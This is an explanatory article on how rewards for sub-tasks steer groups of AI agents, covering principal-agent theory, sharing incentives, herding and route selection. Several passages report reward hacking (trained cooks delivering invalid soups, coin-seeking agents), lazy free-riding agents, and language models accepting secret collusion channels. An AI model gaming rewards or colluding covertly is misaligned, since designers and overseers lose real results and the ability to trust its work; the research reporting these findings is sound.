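# How rewards for sub-tasks steer groups of AI agents

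## Agents, sub-tasks and rewards

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. When a problem splits into parts, several agents can work on different parts at the same time, and whoever runs them can attach a different reward to each part. The rewards may influence which parts the agents attempt and in what order, whether they share what they find, and which route they take to the goal if there are several.

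Economists call this arrangement a principal-agent problem. One party delegates work to others who know things it cannot easily observe and who may have different goals. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the same theory applies to groups of AI agents.

### A theorem with two routes

Suppose a mathematician wants a proof of theorem T and has several agents available. T follows easily from two smaller theorems, lemmas A1 and A2, together. It also follows easily from lemmas B1 and B2 together. The mathematician prefers the A lemmas because later proofs can reuse them.

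The mathematician is the *designer* (the "principal" in economics), the person or system that sets the rewards and cares about the final result. Each lemma is a *sub-task*, a part of the problem that agents can attempt and check separately, and an accepted proof of it is a *sub-solution*. The *verifier* is whatever decides whether a sub-solution counts. Here it would be a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof; for software it might be a test suite, and for an essay, another model acting as judge. A *sub-task graph* shows which sub-tasks agents must solve before others. In this one, arrows run to T from A1 and A2, and separately from B1 and B2. Each pair is a *route*, one of two or more sets of sub-solutions that would each be enough to reach the goal. The *reward schedule* lists the reward for each sub-solution and for the final result, who receives it, and on what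 conditions.

An agent's best choice usually depends on what the other agents are doing. Suppose two agents each have time for one lemma, and the schedule rewards both if T is proved and neither otherwise. If one is working on B2, the other should take B1, since A1 without A2 doesn't prove T. If one is working on A2, the other should take A1. Both pairings are *equilibria*, sets of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The designer prefers one of them, but the schedule rewards both equally. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, calls for mechanisms that direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria.

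A schedule is *incentive-compatible* if the behaviour the designer wants is each agent's best choice. In the stronger sense of the term, that behaviour is best whatever the other agents do. In the weaker sense, it need only be best when the others also behave as wanted, so an unwanted equilibrium can exist alongside the wanted one.

Paying more for the A lemmas leaves route B open in case A2 turns out to be false or far harder than it looked. Forbidding work on the B lemmas would be simpler, but the agents would then be stuck. Rauba and colleagues describe both options. A decision rule restricts what can happen, while a transfer rule assigns payments and leaves the choice to the agents. *Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2026) divides up a large proof project through a market in bounties (posted rewards for stated sub-tasks) instead of a central plan for a similar reason, which is that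 such projects run into unexpected problems, such as gaps in the textbook's own proofs.

Many projects have no alternative routes. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, analysed graphs in which the project is complete only when agents have solved every sub-task. Rewards on such a graph can change the order and speed of the work, and whether agents practise *partial-progress sharing* (publishing each sub-solution as soon as they find it), but not which sub-solutions exist at the end. When there are alternative routes, rewards also affect which sub-tasks get solved, and effort can be wasted in a new way, because the group may prove A1 and B1 and still have no proof of T. A higher reward for A1 may draw agents away from work that the project may not need, or away from the only lemma still missing on route B. A theorem about graphs that require every sub-task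 therefore does not establish which route agents will take when there are several.

### Three meanings of "reward"

The word covers three things in work on AI agents, and they act on different parties.

A *training reward* is a number that a learning algorithm uses to update a model's weights, the parameters that determine its behaviour. Roughly, the algorithm makes actions more likely if they were followed by a higher reward than expected. The model need never see the number, which is no longer used after training. The model keeps the dispositions it learned, which may not be the ones the designer intended. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that the trained agent need not want reward as a result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known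 example in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Agents trained with a high reward for A1 and A2 might likewise learn to prefer lemmas of that style, and keep that preference after the designer has changed the rewards.

A *stated payment* is an offer written in the prompt, such as "prove A1 and earn 100 dollars". It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can steer the model only to the extent that the model's existing training makes it respond to such offers. Often no real money is involved, as in *Agent Hunt*, where the bounties were in simulated dollars.

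Two experiments from 2026 give reason to doubt that stated payments improve models' work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight short tasks from experimental economics, such as sums and small sudokus. The models got 68.6% right when promised 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no pay. The proposed explanation is that models "have no effort margin to adjust". *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives evidence against that explanation, though not against the finding. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and simply urging them to do well improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, as rated by blind judge models. So models can adjust their effort on longer writing tasks, but the incentive did not get them to do so. When the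 prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a cause the model had ranked high, its work beat the version written for a low-ranked cause in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Neither experiment let a model choose between sub-tasks with different prices, which is the choice that matters for routes A and B. A model that works no harder for money might still pick the better-paid lemma, if only because it takes the price as a sign of what the designer wants done first.

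An *operator payment* is real money paid to the person or company running the agent. The operator decides which model to run, on which sub-task and with how large a budget. Belotti and colleagues calculated that, at a hypothetical 25 cents per correct answer, twenty attempts at a task would leave the operator with between $2.66 and $3.92 after model costs, depending on the model. A real bounty on A1 could therefore lead operators to send many agents there, even if no agent responds to the bounty itself.

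Results about one kind of reward do not carry over to the others without further argument. The standard economic theorems concern parties that choose whatever has the highest expected payoff. That is a fair first description of a commercial operator, but a much less certain one of a language model reading a prompt. A training run shows the effect of repeated weight updates, which is no reason to expect the same effect from putting the same numbers in a prompt. Likewise, if a bonus promised in a prompt fails, training on the same bonus might still work. A designer could try to connect the two by training a model to collect the payments its prompts describe, but would need to test whether the habit extends to new prices and new sub-tasks.

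### What the designer has to decide

A reward schedule settles what earns a reward, how much, who receives it, when, and on whose check. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, shows all of these decisions in a working schedule. Teams built autonomous systems that found and repaired flaws in software. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), an account of one such system, sets out the scoring: 2 points for an input that triggers a flaw, 6 for a valid patch, 1 for a correct assessment of a vulnerability report, and a further point for submitting related items as a bundle. Each of these shrank with time according to the factor

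$$\tau = 0.5 + \frac{\text{time remaining}}{2 \times \text{time window}},$$

so that a patch was worth 6 points at the opening of the window, 4.5 halfway through and 3 at the deadline. An accuracy multiplier then reduced the score of systems that submitted wrong answers. There were also penalties, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), for sending in several patches for the same underlying flaw, which would otherwise have been a cheap way to guess.

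*PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers validated patches by hand after the competition, so it was not enough for a patch to stop the demonstrated crash and pass the functional tests. Points went to the teams, who could not intervene in their systems after deploying them. Any influence the scoring schedule had therefore came mainly through engineers' decisions about what to build beforehand.

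Of all the decisions about a reward, who receives it has the most options. Banerjee and colleagues give each reward to the first agent that publicly shares a solution, which is the usual rule of priority in science. A designer can instead reward the whole team equally, or reward each contributor according to what it added. The last option requires *credit assignment*, which means deciding how much of a joint result each agent or step is responsible for. One method, in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), compares the joint outcome with the outcome when one agent is absent. In the theorem example, if one agent proves A1, another proves A2 and nobody else is working, removing either agent leaves T unproved, so each gets credit for the entire result. If a second pair has meanwhile finished route B, T has a proof without the A agents, so the same rule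 gives them no credit, even though the designer wanted A1 all along. The rule would need to value the reusable lemma separately.

### Paying for the result or for its parts

The simplest schedule rewards agents only for a proof of T. It cannot get the relative value of the parts wrong, because it sets no reward for them, and if the verifier is sound, every reward is for a real proof. This schedule has two weaknesses.

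One problem with rewarding only the final result is that the signal is sparse. A learner that never reaches that result by chance never receives a reward, and so has nothing to learn from. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained pairs of small neural networks to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must deliver soup together. When only delivered soup was rewarded, the networks scored zero in all five training runs in both kitchens. Sparse rewards can still work in some cases. In a foraging game with short episodes, rewarding only the final result led to a score of 0.70 of the maximum, against 0.66 with hand-set rewards for getting closer to food. The extra rewards sped up learning but did not improve the final score, given how much the runs varied.

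The other weakness is that agents can free-ride if the whole team shares the reward. Suppose a proof of T pays 100, split equally among four agents, and an hour's work by one agent costs that agent 4 and raises the chance of a proof by ten percentage points. The hour is worth 10 to the group but only 2.5 to the agent, so the agent does better by staying idle. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas designers can try to build agents that don't. But training can produce idle agents even without that dislike, because when a team succeeds, a shared reward strengthens whatever each member did, including doing nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes the resulting "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on the others, as a persistent problem for language models as well as for older systems.

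Giving the whole reward to the agent that finishes first removes free-riding but creates secrecy. Banerjee and colleagues show that when only the last sub-task in a chain is rewarded, each agent does best by withholding its intermediate results, so the others repeat the work.

Rewarding sub-tasks gives agents something to learn from, or to earn, long before they are close to the goal. In training, a sub-task reward added to the reward for the final result is called a *shaping reward*. The risk is that the designer rewards a means as if it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix the two. A designer who rewards A1 believes that A1 leads to T. If that belief is wrong, or if the verifier accepts a trivial version of A1, agents can collect the reward without bringing T any closer. This is *reward hacking*,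 or gaming, which means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve what the designer wanted.

In the Overcooked experiment, the game's built-in shaping rewards gave 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, whether or not it matched the order. In one kitchen, a counter separated the cooks and only one of them could supply ingredients. Over 150 test episodes, the trained pairs delivered 407 soups, all of them invalid, and 386 contained one onion instead of the required three. This loophole was only part of the problem. Each reward went to whichever cook had acted, and the supplier earned nothing for handing over onions. When Urgun and Gungor kept the same list of rewards, including the one for picking up invalid soups, but split each reward between the cooks, the average score rose from 0.4 to 65.6, a little over three correct soups per episode.

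Most large systems mix the two kinds of payment. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys eight families of training reward for teams of language models and finds that the larger-scale methods usually combine several. The clearest published example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which one model learns to hand out work to copies running in parallel. Its training reward is

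$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}},$$

where the terms reward the final result, genuine parallel speed-up, and sub-agents finishing what they started. Moonshot lowers the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training. The part-payments are there to get the model started and disappear before it can learn to live off them. Zhang also noticed that methods with many part-payments tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few, but the methods have never met in a direct comparison, and Zhang offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

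### Kinds of evidence

A proof in a model, unlike an experiment, covers every case that meets its assumptions. Banerjee and colleagues assume that agents maximise expected reward and that the time each agent needs for a sub-task is random with a known average. Under these assumptions their conclusions about sharing are certain, but the proof does not show whether actual AI agents resemble those in the model. Hadfield and Koh judged in September 2025 that evidence on AI behaviour was too limited to assume so, and warned that small departures from the model can grow large once many agents respond to one another.

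A training run can establish cause and effect, because the designer can change one entry in the schedule and leave everything else alone. The finding about the two cooks was established this way, using two small networks, five runs per condition and a learning method that keeps each agent's reward separate. A method that pools the rewards would not distinguish which agent received them. Any claim about how much of the finding holds for a hundred language models is an extrapolation.

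Prompted experiments cost little to run and can use the models that people deploy. They measure how particular models respond to particular wording, and newer models may respond differently. They also measure only the behaviour that the experiment allows. For example, a test of accuracy on assigned sums does not show which of two lemmas an agent would pick.

A case study such as *Agent Hunt* shows that an arrangement can work and reveals difficulties that modelers didn't anticipate. But without a parallel run with different bounties, no one can tell whether the agents chose their sub-tasks because of the bounties or would have chosen them anyway.

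## Theory of rewards when every sub-task must be solved

When only the final result earns a reward, agents do best by hiding their intermediate findings. Large enough rewards for sub-tasks can remove this incentive. Banerjee and colleagues calculated how large these rewards must be in a model they call the treasure-hunt game, where each solution, like a clue, unlocks the next. The game has no alternative routes to the final result and ends when agents have solved every sub-task.

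### The treasure-hunt game

The designer starts with an acyclic graph of sub-tasks, meaning that no chain of sub-tasks leads back to where it began, and sets a reward $R_u$ for each sub-task $u$. An agent can start a sub-task once it knows the solutions to all the sub-tasks that come before it.

The time agent $i$ takes to solve sub-task $u$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $a_i s_u$, where $a_i$ is the agent's ability and $s_u$ is the sub-task's simplicity. The average time is therefore $1/(a_i s_u)$. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so if an agent has worked on a sub-task for ten hours without success, its expected remaining time is the same as when it started.

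An agent that solves a sub-task can publish the solution at once, which is called partial-progress sharing. It then collects the reward, and all the other agents learn the solution and can move on. Alternatively, it can hoard the solution and start on the next sub-task while the others are still working on the current one. Hoarding is risky because the reward goes to the first agent that publishes, and another agent may solve the same sub-task in the meantime. Agents know only their own progress and what others have published.

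In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) independently developed essentially the same game. The philosopher Michael Strevens had argued that scientists need something like a social contract to make them share, since each would gain by keeping results secret. Heesen replies that scientists will share without one if intermediate results earn enough credit.

### Two agents and two sub-tasks

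Suppose two equally able agents must solve sub-task $p$ and then sub-task $q$. An agent working alone needs, on average, half an hour for $p$ and an hour for $q$.

If both agents share, they are level throughout and each expects half of the total, $(R_p+R_q)/2$.

Now suppose agent 1 hoards and agent 2 shares. Half the time, agent 2 solves $p$ first and publishes it. Agent 2 takes $R_p$, the two race for $q$ on equal terms, and agent 1 expects $R_q/2$. The other half of the time, agent 1 solves $p$ first and keeps quiet. It works on $q$ at a rate of one per hour while agent 2 works on $p$ at a rate of two per hour. Agent 1 therefore has a 1/3 chance of finishing $q$ first and collecting both rewards. With probability 2/3, agent 2 solves $p$ first, publishes it and takes $R_p$, and agent 1 again expects $R_q/2$. Altogether, agent 1 expects

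$$\frac12\cdot\frac{R_q}{2}+\frac12\left[\frac13\,(R_p+R_q)+\frac23\cdot\frac{R_q}{2}\right]=\frac{2R_p+7R_q}{12}.$$

This exceeds $(R_p+R_q)/2$ exactly when $R_q$ is more than four times $R_p$. For an agent that has just solved $p$, hoarding raises its chance of winning $q$ from 1/2 to 2/3 but carries a 2/3 chance of losing $R_p$. The expected gain is therefore $R_q/6$ and the expected loss is $2R_p/3$, which gives the factor of four.

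The two agents always divide the same total, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the threshold is the same whether the other agent shares or hoards. Sharing is therefore a dominant strategy (best whatever the other does) when $4R_p > R_q$, and hoarding is dominant when $4R_p < R_q$. The table shows what an agent expects to earn under three ways of dividing 90 dollars.

| $R_p$ | $R_q$ | Share against a sharer | Hoard against a sharer | Share against a hoarder | Hoard against a hoarder |
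|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 18 | 72 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 80 | 45 | 48.33 | 41.67 | 45 |

In the bottom row, both agents hoard and each still expects 45 dollars, so neither gains from secrecy. The designer is worse off because the project takes 55 minutes on average instead of 45.

### Pay in proportion to difficulty

The same reasoning covers any number of agents and sub-tasks. The product $R_u s_u$ is in effect the hourly rate of sub-task $u$, the average amount an agent of ability 1 would earn per hour by working on $u$ alone.

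Take an agent $i$ that has secretly solved $u$ and is working on the next sub-task, $v$. Write $A$ for the total ability of all the agents and $a_{-i}$ for the ability of everyone except $i$. The others solve $u$ at the rate $a_{-i}s_u$, and if they do, the hoarder loses $R_u$. Meanwhile it solves $v$ at the rate $a_i s_v$. If it succeeds, it has $R_v$ for certain, where in an open race it would have won $v$ only with probability $a_i/A$, so its lead is worth $R_v a_{-i}/A$. Sharing is at least as good as hoarding if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

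$$a_{-i}\,R_u s_u \;\ge\; a_i\,\frac{a_{-i}}{A}\,R_v s_v, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad R_u s_u \ge \frac{a_i}{A}\,R_v s_v.$$

The condition is hardest to meet for the most able agent. Banerjee and colleagues prove that when the sub-tasks form a single line, sharing by everyone is an equilibrium if $R_u s_u \ge \alpha R_v s_v$ for every $u$ that comes before $v$, where $\alpha$ is the most able agent's share of total ability. Two equal agents have $\alpha = 1/2$, which gives the four-to-one threshold again. Ten equal agents have $\alpha = 1/10$, so sharing by everyone is still an equilibrium when an early sub-task's hourly rate is only a tenth of a later one's.

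For general acyclic graphs, the proven condition is stricter and requires $R_u s_u \ge R_v s_v$ whenever $v$ depends on $u$, directly or through other sub-tasks. The allowance of $\alpha$ no longer applies because agents may now have several sub-tasks open and choose among them.

Rewards proportional to difficulty, measured by the average time a sub-task takes, meet both conditions. In that case $R_u = c/s_u$ for some constant $c$, and every sub-task yields the same average reward per hour, $c$. The designer doesn't need to know how able the agents are.

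Giving the same reward for every stage can fail to encourage sharing. In one of Heesen's examples, two equal scientists work on two stages, each worth 16 units of credit, but the second stage is three times as quick as the first. Each scientist would earn 16 if both shared, but one who hoards while the other shares earns 17, so both hoard.

A large prize for the final theorem can fail in the same way. Suppose there are four equal agents, lemmas A1 and A2 each take one agent ten hours, and deriving T from them takes one hour. A designer who offers 100 dollars for each of the three is paying 10 dollars an hour for the lemmas and 100 for T. Once A1 is public, whoever solves A2 does better to keep it secret and finish T alone. To prevent this, the reward for T must be no more than 40 dollars. The delay here would be short because T takes only an hour, but it becomes serious when the overpaid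 step is also long. Heesen points out that science often rewards results by their value instead of their difficulty, with extra credit for whoever combines them, and suggests that these may be the cases where scientists keep secrets.

An equilibrium in which everyone shares is of limited use if the agents might settle into another one. Banerjee and colleagues could rule out other equilibria only for two agents, or when a sufficiently able group commits to sharing beforehand. *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (Heesen, 2017) removes most of this limitation. On a line with proportional pay, sharing is the only equilibrium, and any agent that deviates alone is worse off. On other graphs, the proof needs further assumptions, including a strict ranking of the hourly rates, so it does not cover exactly proportional pay.

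Heesen also shows that the agents don't need to be good at game theory. They can play the game repeatedly, usually keeping their last strategy but occasionally trying another at random and switching to it if it earns a higher reward. If they experiment rarely enough, they end up sharing in nearly every round. This is encouraging for agents that learn by trial and error, but the proof covers only this simple rule and a few similar ones, not the training of neural networks.

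### How much time sharing saves

Suppose a project has $m$ equally hard sub-tasks that must be solved in order, and $n$ equally able agents, each of which needs an hour on average to solve one sub-task alone. If the agents share their solutions, all $n$ work on the same sub-task and solve it in $1/n$ hours on average, so the project takes $m/n$ hours. If only the last sub-task earns a reward, nobody publishes anything and each agent works through all the sub-tasks alone. The project then takes as long as the luckiest agent needs, which is on the order of $m$ hours when the line of sub-tasks is reasonably long. With 20 sub-tasks, 10 agents need an average of 2 hours with sharing and about 14 without, compared with 20 for a single agent.

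Banerjee and colleagues prove a more general result for agents that differ only in overall ability, meaning that an agent twice as fast as another at one sub-task is twice as fast at all of them. On any acyclic graph, every equilibrium in which all agents share has the shortest possible expected completion time. The order of work makes no difference, because the group gets through the remaining work equally fast whichever open sub-tasks it chooses.

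The figure of $m/n$ is optimistic for AI agents. First, it assumes that agents work independently, so that ten on one lemma are ten times as fast as one, but ten copies of the same model may well try the same idea and fail together. Second, it assumes that using a published solution takes no effort. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), self-interested language-model agents could build on procedures their peers had developed, but reading them used up tokens (the units of text a model processes) from the same limited supply the agents needed for their own work. The agents did build on one another's skills, yet the groups did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens. Reusing a lemma that a proof checker has accepted probably takes less effort than reusing a procedure, since an agent can cite the lemma without studying its proof, but the agent still has to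 find the lemma and see that it is relevant.

### Herding

When several sub-tasks are open at once, rewards also affect which one the agents attempt first. Under the conditions above, all the agents work on the open sub-task with the highest hourly rate. Banerjee and colleagues call this herding.

Crowding doesn't put agents off a sub-task. Ten equal agents solve it ten times as fast as one, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being first, so each expects the same reward per hour as if it were alone. But the highest-reward sub-tasks are finished first. An agent that starts on a lower-reward one gives up part of its share of the higher rewards, even though the sub-task it chose would still have been there afterwards.

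A small change in rewards can therefore move the entire group. If two equally hard lemmas pay 100 and 101 dollars, every agent starts on the second. If the designer raises the reward for the first to 102 dollars, they all switch. Agents are indifferent only when rewards are exactly proportional to difficulty, and then any division of the group between the two lemmas is an equilibrium.

This gives the designer fine control over the order of work. To have agents attempt a doubtful lemma early, the designer can pay slightly more than the proportional rate for it, as long as everything it depends on has an hourly rate at least as high. The agents still solve the other lemmas, so the higher reward affects only the order in which they prove them all.

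Herding doesn't delay the project if agents differ only in overall ability, but it can delay it a lot if they are specialists. Banerjee and colleagues consider $m$ independent sub-tasks and $m$ agents, each fast at one sub-task and slow at the rest. The project takes $m/2$ hours if the agents herd, but roughly $\log m$ hours if each begins with its own speciality. With ten agents, these times are 5 hours and 2.9 hours. In general, herding can take up to $m$ times as long as the best allocation, however many agents there are.

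Heesen gives the smallest example, in which two scientists must complete two stages in either order and each is twice as fast at a different one. They need 35 minutes on average if each starts with the stage it is good at, and 40 if they work on both stages together. When the reward for one stage is more than twice the reward for the other, the only equilibrium is for both to start on that stage. By Banerjee and colleagues' theorem, any difference in reward makes this an equilibrium, though not always the only one. A designer with specialised agents must choose between small differences in reward, which lead all agents to the same stage, and equal rewards per hour, which leave the division of labour to chance.

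A different way of dividing rewards spreads agents across tasks. *Choose Your Battles* (2025) analyses a system that rewards each agent working on a task in proportion to its contribution to the progress, with further progress on the same task worth less and less. Each agent that joins a task reduces the others' rewards, so agents go where they add the most. This system requires a way to measure progress before the task is complete, which a proof checker cannot provide.

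There is some evidence that people herd. Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), in *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, divided 733 participants in a bioinformatics programming contest into matched groups with different disclosure rules. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, participants who could see one another's intermediate work tried fewer approaches, and their scores rose smoothly until they clustered near the maximum. Performance was less stable when participants saw others' work only at the end. The comparison is imperfect because, as a review in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell notes, payouts were lower under intermediate disclosure and participants in the other condition had effectively no way to get credit for work that others reused. Participants who saw intermediate work also converged on methods for a single problem, whereas the theorem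 is about the order in which agents take up different sub-tasks.

### Contests with prizes for partial progress

Agents in the treasure-hunt game never give up, because effort doesn't reduce their utility and every sub-task has a solution. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) drops both assumptions. In its model, two competitors must complete stage A and then stage B. Effort reduces their utility, stage A may be impossible, and either competitor can quit at any time. News that one competitor has completed A encourages the other by showing that A is possible, but also discourages them because they are now behind.

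Competitors also learn from a lack of progress. Suppose a competitor thinks there is an even chance that A is possible, and expects that each of the two competitors would need a day on average if it is. After a day of failure, it lowers the chance to 27%, or to 12% if a public leaderboard shows that its rival has failed too. A leaderboard therefore makes both give up sooner when nobody is making progress. Bimpikis and colleagues compare a leaderboard that has prizes for both stages with a single grand prize and no news, at the same expected cost. The project is more likely to be completed with the grand prize, but if it is completed, it takes less time with the leaderboard.

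A third design can do better than both. The designer announces nothing until a set date, then reveals whether anyone has completed A and pays a prize for it, split equally if both competitors have. The proof that this silent period beats the leaderboard is fairly general, but the proof that it beats the grand prize covers only the limiting case in which B takes far longer than A and A initially seems unlikely to be possible.

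The best policy in the treasure-hunt game is to publish immediately, while in Bimpikis and colleagues' contest it is to wait. This is because publishing in the treasure-hunt game gives the others the solution itself, which they can build on, whereas in the contest they learn only that a solution exists and must still find their own. A group of AI agents proving lemmas in a shared library is closer to the treasure-hunt game. The contest model would suit a designer that keeps submissions private until the end.

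If the designer cannot see who has completed A, the prize must be large enough to make the leader reveal that it has done so. The prize is large enough if it covers what the leader gives up, which is the value of being in B with no rival minus the value with a rival that keeps competing.

This paper and *Award Structure in Collaborative Contests*, an unfinished project by Siderius and Mostagir (2019), both use the Netflix Prize as an example. Netflix offered a million dollars for improving the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%, with annual prizes for progress, the first of which required a 1% improvement. The contest had a public leaderboard, but most teams posted their progress close to the annual deadline, so in practice there were silent periods. A team reached the 10% target, but Netflix concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work needed to use it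 (American Economic Association, *Incentivizing innovation*, 2020).

Siderius and Mostagir's model is closer to the treasure-hunt game, since publishing a stage lets everyone catch up, but effort reduces an agent's payoff. If only the final result pays, nobody publishes voluntarily. If each stage pays far more than the next, everyone publishes at once. Between these extremes, a project with two stages can settle into publication cycles, in which agents that have solved the first stage all wait for the same date to publish. An agent that waits risks splitting the prize or losing it, but after a long wait most rivals have solved the stage themselves, so publishing helps few of them. Cycles of several lengths can be equilibria under the same rewards, so the reward schedule does not fully determine how secretive the group will be. Prizes for partial progress are most useful for moderately tractable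 problems. When a problem is very easy or nearly hopeless, the best prize for the first stage shrinks to zero.

### How well the assumptions hold

Proportional pay requires the designer to know how hard each sub-task is. On a line there is room for error. If every estimate is within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true value, sharing remains an equilibrium as long as

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

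Banerjee and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round. The correct version allows errors of 82% with ten equal agents and 33% with two, but only 5% if one agent has 90% of the total ability. Other graphs have no such margin, although a designer can protect against mistakes by deliberately setting the rewards for earlier sub-tasks too high. Even an 82% margin may be too narrow for open research problems, since a lemma that looks like an afternoon's work can take weeks, and some bounties in the *Agent Hunt* proof market were mispriced.

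Each reward in the game also stays the same until someone claims it. A designer whose agents are stuck on a lemma will be tempted to raise the reward, but agents that expect this have a new reason to withhold a proof. If the other agents together would need ten hours on average to solve the lemma, an agent that already has the proof gains by waiting whenever the reward rises by more than 10% an hour. Falling rewards, such as those in the AI Cyber Challenge, give agents a reason to submit sooner. *Dynamic Development Contests* (Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan, 2024) recommends raising the reward over time when the budget is tight, but in its setting the organiser inspects suppliers' progress, which makes it harder for them to withhold finished work. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which prizes that depended on how a contest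 had gone so far could improve its results. Fixed rewards are therefore easier to analyse, but not necessarily the best choice.

The verifier in the game never makes a mistake. With an unreliable one, sharing carries a risk that the theorems leave out, because once the verifier accepts a wrong solution, every agent starts building on it. The game also assumes that every sub-task is solvable, so it has no reward for discovering that a lemma is false. An agent that finds a counterexample to A2 earns nothing by publishing it, and the others may go on trying to prove A2. Heesen leaves open whether agents would still share if the project as a whole might fail. A related gap is that some results are too small to earn a reward. The remedy is to split the project into smaller sub-tasks and reward each one.

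The theory partly covers collusion, in which some agents privately pool their partial results and rewards while the rest continue to share. Banerjee and colleagues show that on a line no such group gains, provided that $R_u s_u \ge \alpha_C R_v s_v$, where $\alpha_C$ is 1 minus the least able agent's share of total ability. For ten equally able agents, this condition raises the required ratio from 0.1 to 0.9. Rewards exactly proportional to difficulty still meet it, but most of the tolerance for error is lost. The stricter ratio is often the relevant one for AI agents, because if a single operator runs nine of the ten, those nine are already such a group. The result also assumes that agents working together are no faster than the sum of their separate speeds.

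Language models do collude in some settings. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes two games in which competing agents were offered a secret communication channel or a secret hint. Models that refused when the offer was explicitly described as unfair accepted the same tool when the wording was neutral, including frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The experiment shows a willingness to coordinate in secret, but neither game had sub-tasks with rewards, so it doesn't show whether agents would collude to hoard lemmas.

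Two further assumptions matter as much as these four. One is that agents must take part. In the game, they leave poorly rewarded sub-tasks until last but still do them, while real agents may quit. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) finds that when scientists can publish partial results, some may drop out after the easy stages, though they would have stayed to the end if only the full solution had counted. Language models also sometimes avoid poorly rewarded steps when they know the rewards.

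The other assumption is that agents pursue their rewards at all. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), language-model agents needed information from one another and lost nothing by passing it on, yet some withheld it. A bonus for sharing improved some models' results, but a few began sending information nobody had requested, since every truthful delivery earned the bonus. Stated rewards may therefore influence whether a model shares more than how hard it works. The unrequested messages also show a risk in the reward schedule, because a bonus for each act of sharing rewards volume, whereas the treasure-hunt game rewards only the first solution to each sub-task.

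## Theory of rewards that favour one route over another

When there are alternative routes, rewards can affect which sub-tasks agents solve as well as when they solve them. How much the designer must pay to move agents onto a particular route depends mainly on whether that route is already an equilibrium. If it is, promising a reward that never has to be paid can be enough.

### Two agents and two routes

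Suppose two agents each choose route A or route B, and neither can finish a route alone. Each earns 3 if both choose A and 4 if both choose B, perhaps because the B lemmas take less computing time. If they choose different routes, they earn nothing. The table shows one agent's earnings.

| | Partner on A | Partner on B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on A | 3 | 0 |
| Agent on B | 0 | 4 |

Both agents choosing A is an equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 3 to 0. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for the same reason. The designer wants A for its reusable lemmas, but the agents' payoffs don't include that benefit. An agent unsure about its partner should choose A only if it thinks the partner will choose A with probability above 4/7.

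The designer could offer a flat bonus of 4.01 for working on A, whatever the partner does. An agent on A then earns 7.01 if its partner is also on A and 4.01 if its partner is on B. An agent on B would earn 0 and 4 in the same two cases. Route A is therefore dominant, so both agents choose it and the designer pays 8.02 in total.

A conditional promise has the same effect. The designer offers 4.01 to any agent that is on A while its partner is on B. Depending on its partner's choice, an agent then earns 3 or 4.01 on A, compared with 0 or 4 on B, so A is again better whatever the partner does. Both agents choose A, so the condition is never met and the designer pays nothing. The promise insures each agent against being alone on A, which was the only reason to avoid it.

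The promise still requires much less reward than the flat bonus if agents make mistakes. If each agent picks B by accident one time in ten, the average reward given out is 0.72 under the promise and 7.22 under the flat bonus.

A flat bonus too small to make A dominant may still help. With a bonus of 1 per agent, an agent does better by choosing A if it thinks the probability that its partner will choose A is above 3/7, compared with 4/7 without the bonus. This bonus is enough if each agent thinks the other is about equally likely to choose A or B, but not if each is nearly certain that the other will choose B.

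### When the promise fails

Dominance applies to agents that choose separately. Two agents that can sign a binding agreement, or that belong to the same operator, will instead compare total rewards, which are 8 for B and 6 for A. They will choose B, and the promise makes no difference because neither of them is on A.

To move such a pair, the designer has to give out bonuses that total more than the difference of 2. It could give each agent 1.01 when both are on A, while still promising 4.01 to an agent that is on A alone. Route A is then dominant for agents that choose separately, and a pair that chooses jointly gets 8.02 there instead of 8. The designer gives out 2.02 in total, about a quarter of what the flat bonus requires.

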